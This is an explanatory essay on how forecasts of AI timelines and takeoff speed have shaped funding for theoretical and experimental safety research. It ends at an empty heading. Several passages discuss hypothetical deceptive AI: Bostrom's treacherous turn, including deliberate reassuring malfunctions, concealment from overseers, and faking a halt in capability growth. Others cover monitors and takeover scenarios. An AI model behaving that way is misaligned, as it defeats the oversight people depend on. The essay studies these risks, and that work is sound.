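# How beliefs about AI takeoff speed and AI timelines have shaped funding for theoretical and empirical safety research

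## The two beliefs and the two kinds of research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and in particular from pursuing aims that their makers never intended. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so funders have to bet on what those systems will be like and when they will appear. Two beliefs strongly influence that bet. The first, called "timelines", is about when AI will be able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, which researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Timelines are short if AGI is expected soon and long if it is expected far in the future. The second is about "takeoff speed", or how quickly AI will go from AGI to superintelligence, which means being far more capable than the best humans in almost every field.

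People in the field often tell a simple story about how these beliefs influenced funding. In this story, donors who feared a fast takeoff funded mathematical theory, because the theory had to be complete before AGI existed. Donors and companies who expected AGI soon, but a gradual takeoff after it, funded experiments on existing AI systems. The story may well be right, but checking it requires careful definitions, because "slow", "fast" and "continuous" have each had several meanings in this debate.

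### A date and a duration

Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 have the same timeline, but they disagree about takeoff speed if one expects superintelligence three months later and the other expects it in 2040.

Forecasters estimate AI timelines and takeoff speed separately. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation of AI progress, published alongside its makers' personal forecasts. One of them, Eli Lifland, gave mid-2032 as his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. He put a 30 percent chance on superintelligence following within a year of that, and 60 percent within three years. The two estimates can also move in opposite directions. By the time of the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecast dates had moved slightly earlier, but the modelled takeoff had become somewhat slower because the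 model now included the time a company needs to retrain its AI before benefiting from better software.

Both numbers are sensitive to how AGI is defined. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two are often forecasting a milder version of it. A less demanding definition makes the expected date earlier and the takeoff longer, because the takeoff starts from a weaker system and has further to go.

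### Two ways to measure a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed, based on the clock time between roughly human-level AI and AI that vastly exceeds humanity's combined intelligence. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a 2020 catalogue of competing definitions, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes, hours or days.

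The meanings of "fast" and "slow" have since shifted. In the fast view that Planned Obsolescence describes, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of automating its own research, and in the slow view the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Bostrom would have called both views moderate. "Fast" now covers takeoffs lasting anything from days to months, and a "slow" or "gradual" takeoff takes years.

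Measuring a takeoff in clock time requires choosing when it starts. But AI will probably surpass people in some abilities long before others, so there may be no particular day on which it reaches human level. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on world economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

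Output that grows at a steady yearly rate *g* doubles after *T* years, where (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2. At 3 percent, a fairly ordinary rate for the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. So in a slow takeoff, the world goes through several years of unprecedented growth before growth becomes explosive, a stage that a fast takeoff skips. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels a third possibility "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

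History mostly looks slow by this measure, and even the Industrial Revolution would count as a slow takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, and any estimate of output that far back is close to guesswork.

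Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, thinks the test misses what worries him. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, a written debate between the two men, he says he expects economic growth to stay near 5 percent until a superintelligence kills everyone. That would correctly count as "fast" under Christiano's test, but no one could have foreseen it from the economic figures. Yudkowsky also doubts that output tracks what AI can do. He observes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely raise output.

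That objection is strong, and it means the two definitions can classify the same events differently. Suppose AI takes five years to go from AGI to superintelligence inside a few companies, while regulation and habit keep it out of most workplaces. Under Bostrom's definition, this takeoff is gradual because it takes years, yet world output may never complete a four-year doubling before superintelligence arrives. A scientist who wants time to study advanced systems would care about how long the takeoff lasts, while economic growth might be the better guide for a politician waiting for the public to notice.

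### Why a slow takeoff can come early

"Slow takeoff" is easily mistaken for a prediction that AI will arrive late. Raemon describes making this mistake for a long time in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. One reason Raemon gives for the confusion is that Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a later date. Raemon would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

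Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who hold slow-takeoff views usually expect the big effects to come further from today.

Whether a gradual takeoff means more powerful AI sooner or later than a fast one depends on what is held fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* supposes that superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way. With a fast takeoff, the world might then look fairly normal until 2039, whereas a gradual one requires AI to be remarkable already in the early 2030s and more powerful at every point along the way. Planned Obsolescence instead fixes the starting point, supposing that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists by mid-2028. From there, a gradual takeoff reaches superintelligence later than a fast one.

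Neither date is fixed. Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach depends on how easily intelligence scales up, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Knowing that a donor expects a slow takeoff is also not enough to know when they expect AGI.

### Continuity is a separate matter

Progress is continuous when each generation of AI is only modestly more capable than the last, with no sudden jump. One way to measure a jump is by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate of progress.

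AI progress can be continuous and still fast. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the standard example. In 2014, one type of image-generating program made poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, programs of the same type were making nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper made small improvements on the one before and used more computing power, and no project got far ahead of the others. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that a company whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times over, and that if those AIs worked on AI research, they might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

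Yudkowsky accepts that some version of continuity will always hold but thinks it offers little comfort, because smooth progress in a technology need not produce smooth effects. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, he says, had almost sustained one an hour earlier. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to wait and behave well, while one that can hide everything has reason to act, so a small gain in skill could produce a large change in behaviour. He also cites chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

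Christiano answers the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected for the ability to build a civilisation, whereas companies will work directly to make AI useful, and things that people deliberately optimise tend to improve steadily. This seems a fair reply about usefulness, but it is weaker for concealment, which no company is trying to improve and which could therefore appear without gradual improvement beforehand.

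### Theory and experiment

*Foundational theory* is mathematical or conceptual work meant to hold for AI systems that do not yet exist. One of its problems is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. For example, nobody can calculate the digit in the 10^100th decimal place of pi, so a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the reasoner already accepts, and probability 0 to everything that contradicts it. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so the probability must be 1 or 0, and the theory does not help the reasoner choose between them.

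Most of the time, any real reasoner, human or machine, lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. An AI trying to predict what a modified copy of its own program would do, for example, may have all the relevant facts and still not have time to work out their consequences. Theorists want rules for reasonable belief in the meantime, and proofs that any reasoner following those rules will avoid certain mistakes. They can do this work with pen and paper, but the proofs cannot show whether the AI that eventually arrives will resemble the reasoner they describe.

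*Empirical work* starts from existing AI systems. Researchers train them, test them or look inside them, and use what they find to improve their methods. In training on human feedback, for example, people read two answers from a language model to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers then look for failures. They may find that the model flatters its users or confidently states falsehoods because the human judges tended to reward such answers. They change the data or the method, retrain the model and check it again. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the company's move from its early GPT-3 model to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as a step towards models that are better aligned with what people want and easier to steer.

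Work like this gives quick answers about existing models. It is uncertain how far those answers will apply to much more capable successors, and people's expectations about this depend partly on their beliefs about takeoff.

### The organisations and the usual account

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For years it was the main centre for foundational theory. Its researchers studied how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, in a programme called agent foundations.

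Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has funded AI safety since 2015. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of the most capable AI models and employ their own safety researchers. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that all three have published safety plans in which AI does more of the safety work as it improves.

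*Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong post, quotes and discusses a passage in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the two beliefs as a "two-by-two matrix". He wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations, partly because a slow takeoff leaves more time to work out safety empirically. The table shows the research people usually match with each combination.

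| | Fast takeoff (days to months) | Gradual takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Safeguards that are ready now; theory would help but may not be finished | Experiments on current systems, repeated on each new generation |
| Long timelines | Foundational theory, complete before AGI exists | Some of both; theory has time to mature, and many experiments can wait for systems closer to AGI |

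Published writing clearly supports parts of this. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* finds that detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AGI is close. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, in which two outsiders try to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, suggests that most of the useful safety work might happen during a gradual takeoff, when researchers could experiment on very powerful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company has dropped the idea of a single dramatic breakthrough, and with it planning for theoretical future scenarios.

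The usual account relies on only two of the four combinations of these beliefs. It compares theorists who fear a fast takeoff but expect to have time to prepare for it with experimenters who expect AGI soon and a gradual takeoff. These groups differ on both beliefs, so comparing them cannot show which belief made the difference. A donor who expects both AGI soon and a fast takeoff is a more informative case, because the first belief favors empirical research and the second favors theory. The large theory grants of 2025 and 2026 also fit the account poorly, since short timelines were common by then even among people who worried little about AI.

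The beliefs may also have come after the choices they are supposed to explain. One commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that Altman's argument rationalised what he wanted to do anyway, and a theorist who likes proofs or a donor who knows a particular group of researchers could be doing the same. If beliefs did shape funding, funders should have cited them when they made their choices, and their spending should have shifted when their forecasts did.

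## How the expected speed of takeoff changes which research is useful

Even if everyone knew that AGI would arrive in 2035, the best safety research to do before then might depend on whether superintelligence would follow two months or five years later. In an online debate soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, one researcher doubted that a fast takeoff would happen, but wrote that if it was plausible at all, it was "by far the most important crux in prioritization within AI safety". To the same researcher, a substantial fraction of the resources going into the field seemed to depend on MIRI's arguments for a fast takeoff.

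### Learning from weaker systems

Empirical work needs time for repeated cycles of testing and retraining. If one cycle takes six months, researchers could complete about ten on systems between AGI and superintelligence during a five-year takeoff, but none during a two-month takeoff.

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) gives an example of what developers could learn from those extra cycles. Developers train a large model and keep testing it on tasks that would expose deception. If its abilities grow gradually, at some point it will try to deceive them and do it badly, before it is capable of killing everyone. They can then test remedies on it and show it to people who doubted there was a problem. Anyone who expects informative failures to come early, as Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy did, has a good reason to fund experiments.

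But the intermediate systems have to last long enough for someone to study them. One of Kulveit's readers imagined an algorithm that went from preschooler level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress would be continuous, but nobody would have time to learn from it. The same reader expected developers to waste even a two-year takeoff, because hard safety problems take longer than that to solve and competition would stop companies from pausing. Kulveit answered that developers could choose to stop training near human level, especially if a small disaster had already frightened them. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving, and then developers would not know when to stop.

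In a fast takeoff, researchers have to foresee most of the faults before any experiment reveals them. One summary of Yudkowsky's position calls this task "more foresight-loaded".

### Who will do the work

In 2022, Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research argued that takeoff speed also determines who else will work on AI safety. In a fast takeoff, the danger of AI seizing power never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research. In a gradual takeoff, commercial systems will show many of the same faults before they become dangerous, and companies will work hard to fix them. Shlegeris concluded that early researchers should try to predict which parts of the problem companies will neglect, and work on those.

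Shlegeris applied this to several well-known research ideas. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. A third idea is to use current AIs to help people evaluate future ones. He came to think companies would adopt simple versions of all three without prompting. Anyone training an AI to answer difficult questions, for example, would naturally use existing AIs to help check the answers. On this view, the early research was valuable mainly because it explored how far such methods could go.

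A gradual takeoff does not clearly favour experiments over theory. Companies will run experiments on their own products anyway, so theory could well be the neglected area. Some people have concluded that a gradual takeoff calls for more work on governance and institutions.

People also disagree about how much alignment work industry would do. In a 2023 debate, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5 to 50 percent of total investment, depending on how severe the risk looked. His opponent, from the AI company Conjecture, expected 1 to 5 percent and doubted that money could easily buy progress. Some of the work might also be useless for superintelligence. One of Shlegeris's readers imagined engineers making a self-driving car behave by adding 1,001 patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car would drive well most of the time, but neither the patches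 nor the habit of patching would help with a much more capable system.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, objected that companies will train their systems to hide problems. Training on human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the judge, so it removes the faults that judges notice and can reward the ones they miss. Companies also keep adjusting a product until customers stop complaining, but they have no such incentive to remove faults that nobody can see. Wentworth therefore expected the danger to be no more obvious in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one.

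Shlegeris replied that people do notice when a widely used system is slightly misaligned, and gave Facebook's news feed as an example. He thought most machine-learning researchers would agree that it pursued clicks in a way that users disliked. Wentworth answered that companies fix exactly this kind of fault. Even the feed's tendency to show people only what they agreed with was visible to outsiders, who pressed Facebook to change it. Wentworth worried instead about faults that nobody had yet traced to the feed.

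That claim is hard to test, because any example Wentworth could give would be a fault that somebody had noticed. His point about incentives is more convincing, and it fits with Shlegeris's advice. If companies predictably leave hidden faults alone, early researchers should study them. The same point undermines the hope that a gradual takeoff will make most of the problem obvious to everyone.

### Where an extra year counts most

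In an essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued that if industry will do so much work in a gradual takeoff, a researcher today might achieve more by preparing for a fast one. They suggested that a slow takeoff could cause as much public concern as climate change, and lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. That work would also be better aimed, because researchers in the middle of a slow takeoff could see what form the dangerous AI was taking. Nobody knows this yet, so early research suffers from what they call "nearsightedness". They thought slow takeoffs were safer for these reasons, and concluded that safety research should generally focus on fast ones.

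To see how strong the argument is, suppose that researchers do *R* years of useful work in total before superintelligence arrives, and that the benefit is *k* ln *R*, where *k* is a constant. Each doubling of the work then brings the same gain. One more researcher-year adds about *k*/*R*, so it matters less when others do more work.

Let the total be 1,000 researcher-years in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a gradual one. An extra year is then worth *k*/1,000 in the fast case and *k*/10,000 in the gradual case, a ratio of ten to one. If the probability of a fast takeoff is *p*, and each project helps in only one of the two cases, preparing for the fast one is better when

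*p* × *k*/1,000 > (1 − *p*) × *k*/10,000.

This simplifies to 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11. On these numbers, a donor who thinks a gradual takeoff is nine times as likely as a fast one should still fund research aimed at the fast one. The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of an extra year in the fast case, relative to the gradual case | Probability of a fast takeoff needed to justify aiming at it |
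|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years | 10 times | 9% |
| Logarithmic returns, 1,000 and 200,000 researcher-years | 200 times | 0.5% |
| Returns that grow with the square root of the work, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years | 3.2 times | 24% |
| Logarithmic returns, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years, but each doubling of work helps only a tenth as much in the fast case | Equal | 50% |

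The second row is closer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "hundreds of times". The third is there because AI safety is a fairly new field, and returns in a young field may not be logarithmic. In a separate essay on research funding, Cotton-Barratt argued that returns are roughly logarithmic in any area with many unrelated problems. His evidence was that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States had grown only linearly while the resources spent on finding them grew exponentially. But he expected higher returns at the very start of a field, and cited a study that counted leading contributors and found square-root growth in new fields and logarithmic growth in mature ones.

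The fourth row is the most serious problem for the argument. If a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless, a little more preparation will hardly change the outcome, however few people are preparing. One reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord raised this objection, and the reply was that it calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody has robust arguments about how difficult the problem is. Shlegeris seemed to give it more weight in a later discussion, where he wrote that if someone thinks there is a 15 percent chance that preventing an AI takeover needs very long research, the best plan may well be to work on the other 85 percent of cases.

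The probability is also uncertain. According to a commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, Christiano recently put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40 percent. That would leave 60 percent for the alternatives, which is above every threshold in the table. But his definition depends on world output, so the 60 percent includes some takeoffs that last for years, which would give researchers some time to experiment.

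The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) accepts that neglected scenarios offer more leverage, but recommends thinking mostly about likely ones because this teaches people more about the world and helps them find better opportunities later. It considers a takeoff lasting months or less quite improbable, and suggests that the best scenarios to work on may be those in which AI takes over within a few years. This is a reasonable compromise for someone unsure how likely each scenario is, although it gives up much of the leverage that made fast takeoffs attractive to work on.

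Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warned against acting as if a fast takeoff were certain when a decision could affect the speed of takeoff. For example, some safety researchers opposed AI modelled on the brain because it would be hard to understand. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought such an AI might be preferable because it might also be slower at improving itself, which could make a fast takeoff less likely.

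### From fast takeoff to theory

This arithmetic favours whatever research would help most in a fast takeoff, which could be experimental rather than mathematical. If AGI arrives in 2035 and resembles the models of 2030, researchers will have had five years to experiment on similar models. They could develop a test for deception that runs in an afternoon and a secure environment for containing a new model, in time for a two-month takeoff.

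Expecting a fast takeoff makes foundational theory the natural choice only for people who also believe that the systems available beforehand will be too different from the dangerous ones for researchers to learn what they need from them. In that case, experiments on existing systems would not help enough, and there would be no time for experiments on the later ones. Researchers would need to understand the dangerous systems before seeing them, and one way to try is to develop general proofs about reasoning and decision-making.

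This premise depends on how closely the AI studied beforehand resembles the first AGI, as well as on takeoff speed. A fast takeoff leaves less time after AGI, but how much people can learn before AGI depends on what kind of AI comes first. Theory can also fail if the AI that arrives is unlike the reasoner described in the proofs.

### Faults that appear only in powerful systems

Even a long takeoff may not provide reliable feedback. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Before the turn, its behaviour would improve as it became more intelligent, so its developers would see an encouraging trend. Bostrom wrote that an AI might even malfunction on purpose in some reassuring way. Its engineers would shut it down, believe they had learned something and place more trust in the next system.

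Yudkowsky and Shlegeris argued in 2025 about how much takeoff speed matters, after MIRI wrote in an explainer that many problems with superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems. Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. People can safely experiment on the baby dragon, but eventually it will be able to burn the city down, and whatever they learned from the baby has to work the first time on the adult. He said it makes little difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature.

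Shlegeris agreed that people cannot safely test an AI that is able to take over. But he said this does not show that lessons from weaker systems will probably fail, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He distinguished when AIs begin to plot against people from when they could succeed. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can study AIs that plot badly and check whether their remedies work. If it starts much later, they will have very capable AIs that are not plotting and can help with the research. The worst case is that both points arrive together, which Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect unless progress is very rapid.

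In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first "critical" try, but disagrees that researchers can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures.

Yudkowsky based his answer on how many things might change. He supposed that two dozen conditions differ between an AI that can be studied safely and one that can kill its observers. In his example, researchers notice twelve of the differences early and imagine another six. Two thirds of the solutions they have tested survive the six differences they missed, but the other third fail, and everyone dies as a result. Another participant objected that two thirds should be plenty if the solutions back each other up, since only one of several monitors has to catch bad behaviour.

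The chance of disaster depends heavily on how many safeguards have to work. Suppose there are six, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failing. If all six have to work, the chance of disaster is 1 − (2/3)^6, or about 91 percent. If one is enough, the chance is (1/3)^6, or about 0.14 percent. Real safeguards would probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and their failures would not be independent, because an intelligent adversary would look for weaknesses they share.

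Some safety measures also fail all at once, even when the technology they protect improves gradually. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (2025) gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because cold rubber seals in one of its boosters let hot gas escape. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has made a related argument about what may change when AI becomes superhuman.

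The possibility of a treacherous turn therefore gives theory a role even in a gradual takeoff, since a proof does not depend on the AI behaving honestly during a test. Experimenters can also study the problem by building fake opportunities for an AI to misbehave and seeing whether it takes them. One participant in the 2025 debate doubted that anyone could make these opportunities realistic enough to fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris replied that researchers could also use them on weaker AIs to improve their methods.

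### When a longer takeoff would not be enough

Shlegeris has traced much of his disagreement with MIRI to takeoff speed. If AIs roughly as capable as people exist for several years before superintelligence, he argued, researchers can study them, have them do safety research and use them to guard against more powerful systems. Everyone would also see that AI was a very big deal. He thought MIRI's explainer left out this possibility and that the omission weakened its argument.

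In another comment, Shlegeris said that Yudkowsky, as he understood him, would expect disaster even if humanity had AGI and could pause for ten years to use it for safety research. Shlegeris listed this under disagreements that result substantially from takeoff speed, but it looks more like a disagreement about how difficult the problem is. A ten-year pause is a very gradual takeoff, and someone who expects to fail anyway would not change their research much if they learned that takeoff will be slow.

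Another participant thought this slightly overstated Yudkowsky's pessimism. In this participant's view, Yudkowsky would see noticeably better odds with ten more years, but would not expect researchers to use the time well. MIRI's researchers believe the field needs a kind of "technical philosophy" that the AI companies are not pursuing. They think ten years is rather short for this work, even with careful help from AI. This argument for theoretical research does not depend on a fast takeoff.

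One of the explainer's editors said even more directly that he did not so far expect the distinction between fast and gradual takeoff to affect what people should do. He was talking mainly about policy, since MIRI by then wanted the world to stop building superintelligence, but his remark is some evidence against the view that MIRI's whole position depends on believing in a fast takeoff.

Theoretical work should also start before a gradual takeoff for more ordinary reasons. A reader of Shlegeris's 2022 post pointed out that even a long takeoff ends in failure if the necessary research takes a year longer than the takeoff. Hiring more people may not help if each result depends on the one before. The same reader noted that proving some approach to AI can never be safe would be more useful now than in five years, because there would be more time to change course. Even a correct theory needs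 time to spread. Scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics, for example.

Bostrom argued the opposite in *Superintelligence*. He thought that most preparations made before a slow takeoff would become obsolete as better solutions appeared. The Center on Long-Term Risk replied in its essay that some fundamental results last. For example, computer scientists worked out decades ago the minimum number of steps that certain tasks require, and those limits will hold for any future AI. Both claims can be true because results about particular systems quickly become outdated while theorems last, though a lasting theorem may not help make anything safe.

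### A sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI

The strongest recent case for preparing before researchers have useful feedback is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different, much more efficient kind of learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's. The brain proves that such an algorithm exists, and he argues that it must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome.

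Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could be trained on something like a single gaming computer's graphics chip. He thinks it might take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the point where the new approach first looks relevant to AGI to superintelligence, whereas he puts the figure in the AI 2027 scenario at millions. He expects this transition to take at most two years and does not rule out it happening within a single training run. The AI would not need to improve itself for this to happen, because the difficult part would already be done.

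Christiano's side of the debate expects AI to improve steadily as people remove one obstacle after another. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff would require some particular obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. He argues that language models begin by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but later limits them. A brain-like AI would have to build up to human understanding, and he sees little reason for it to stop there.

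This scenario removes most of the feedback that a gradual takeoff would provide. Developers might not release the new AI before it became superintelligent, so customers would have no chance to discover its faults. Experiments on language models could be misleading, because the dangerous system would be a different kind of AI. Byrnes also does not expect much help from the new AIs themselves, since any that were good enough to do alignment research would find it easier to invent superintelligence.

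He concludes that people should work out alignment methods and testing procedures before the new approach seems relevant. He does this by studying the brain, rather than by doing mathematics as MIRI does or running experiments on language models. Biology already provides a working example of the kind of system he fears, so even someone who expects a very sudden takeoff can use evidence.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. If 95 percent of the useful work prepares for that path and 5 percent for his scenario, and returns are logarithmic, an extra year of work on his scenario would be worth 19 times as much as a year on the smooth path if the two were equally likely. The extra year would be better spent on his scenario as long as its probability was above 5 percent.

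Critics dispute that it is that likely. One expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, and says this doesn't depend much on whether language models lead to AGI. Another doubts that the right algorithm would let training use so few resources, because an AI also has to test what it has learned, which can take a lot of them. Byrnes also expects language models to remain everyday research aids. If they become better researchers than that, they might help find the algorithm he is worried about. He considered this and said it would not change his main concern, which is what happens after somebody finds the algorithm.

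## How expected arrival dates change which research can finish in time

Suppose everyone agreed that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take one year, and disagreed only about whether AGI would arrive in 2030 or 2045. The later date would give researchers 15 more years to prepare, but no more time to study AGI itself. It would also give the field longer to recruit people and raise money, but make it harder to guess how AGI will work. Some of these effects favor theory and others favor experiment.

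### The deadline effect

A safety method that arrives after the dangerous system is already running is too late. Suppose a research programme needs *L* years, is worth *V* when complete and is worthless until then. If *T* is the number of years until the deadline, the programme's expected value is

*V* × P(*T* > *L*).

A donor who was certain that the deadline was five years away would value a ten-year programme at nothing.

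Hardly anyone is that certain, which weakens the effect considerably. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) uses the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from a plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of "transformative AI" within five years at about one in five, where the term means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is already doubling the pace of scientific progress. A book therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have had with no deadline.

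The discount is larger for people who expect AGI sooner, but still not overwhelming. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario and a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks is 2030. Ord breaks this forecast down by American presidential term, which lets readers calculate the discount for projects of different lengths.

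| Date the research pays off | Approximate wait from March 2026 | Chance that such AI has not arrived by then | Payoff needed to match work that helps at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 3 years | 72% | 1.4 times as large |
| January 2033 | 7 years | 37% | 2.7 times as large |
| January 2037 | 11 years | 24% | 4.2 times as large |

The last column is one divided by the probability. A donor who considered only the median would reject an 11-year programme, but one who used the whole forecast would still fund it if it promised more than about four times as much as the alternative. Ord thinks differences this large between options are fairly common. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

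Unfinished work can also be worth something. If it is worth a fraction *f* of the finished work, the expected value becomes

*V* × [P(*T* > *L*) + *f* × P(*T* ≤ *L*)].

For the 11-year programme in the table, *f* = 0.25 raises the total from 24 to 43 percent of *V*. Experiments usually have a higher *f* than theory, because a test for deception is useful even if nobody builds the next one, while half a proof may be useless. But a large theory programme can produce complete theorems along the way. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that future AI researchers could take over unfinished agendas, although a commenter on the post pointed out that somebody would have to choose to assign them that work.

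### Critch's three time scales

An expected arrival date matters only in relation to how long the research takes, and few people have published estimates of that. One exception is Andrew Critch, who worked at MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley. His slides for a talk, *Superintelligence alignment as the world's top research priority*, compare three research agendas that were current at the time.

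*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, was at the experimental end of safety research, while MIRI's agent foundations programme was at the theoretical end. The paper described problems that researchers could study with existing methods, such as how a program that learns by trial and error can explore its surroundings without doing damage.

A newer MIRI agenda on machine learning fell between them. MIRI (2016) announced it in May of that year, and it consisted of eight theoretical problems about systems like today's but far more capable. In one of them, a program learns to recognise tanks from photographs in which every tank is under a cloudy sky and every scene without a tank is sunny. These photographs don't show whether the tanks or the clouds matter, so when the program is given a picture of a tank in sunshine, it should detect the ambiguity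 and query a person.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes an existing method in which a program keeps several models that fit the examples so far and asks for help whenever their answers to a new case differ by more than a set amount. The method provably works when the range of possible models is small or very simple and includes the true one. Neither condition is realistic for an AI acting in the world, so even this agenda needed a lot of theory before anyone could use it.

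| Time until impact | Purpose | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Fixing foreseeable faults in products under development, such as self-driving cars | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 10 years | Making highly intelligent systems safe if they use current machine-learning methods | MIRI's machine-learning agenda |
| 15 years | Extending probability theory, game theory and decision theory | Agent foundations |

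In a footnote, Critch called the time scales "my own judgments based on proximity and difficulty of applications". A 15-year estimate could therefore mean that the mathematics is hard, or that nobody will have a system to apply it to until then.

The slides are undated but almost certainly come from December 2016. Their spending figures run up to that year. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) links to slides for Critch's talk to the Society for Risk Analysis on superintelligence as a top priority. *SRA 2016 Annual Meeting* (2016), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's programme for a session it organised, lists him as a speaker on 14 December. The programme gives his talk a different title, which leaves a little doubt.

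Counting from 2016, the three agendas would have had their impact in 2021, 2026 and 2031. Critch said that experts generally saw about a 50 percent chance that AI could do most human jobs within 30 years. By that forecast, all three agendas had plenty of time, so the deadline gave donors no reason to prefer experiments. A donor who expected AGI in 2028 would have dropped agent foundations. MIRI's own timelines shortened soon afterwards, and its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced new research directions.

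The exact numbers deserve little weight, because MIRI found it difficult to predict its progress even one year ahead. For 2016, it expected limited progress on how an AI could trust the reasoning of its own future versions. It had seen no major advance on this problem since 2012 and planned to work on it less. Then a new theory, logical induction, unexpectedly solved several of the problem's open questions. MIRI also expected modest progress that year on making AI systems tolerate their designers' errors, a focus of the machine-learning agenda, but made only limited progress. By MIRI's own grading, parts of the 15-year agenda moved faster than parts of the 10-year one.

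### How much AGI will resemble present AI

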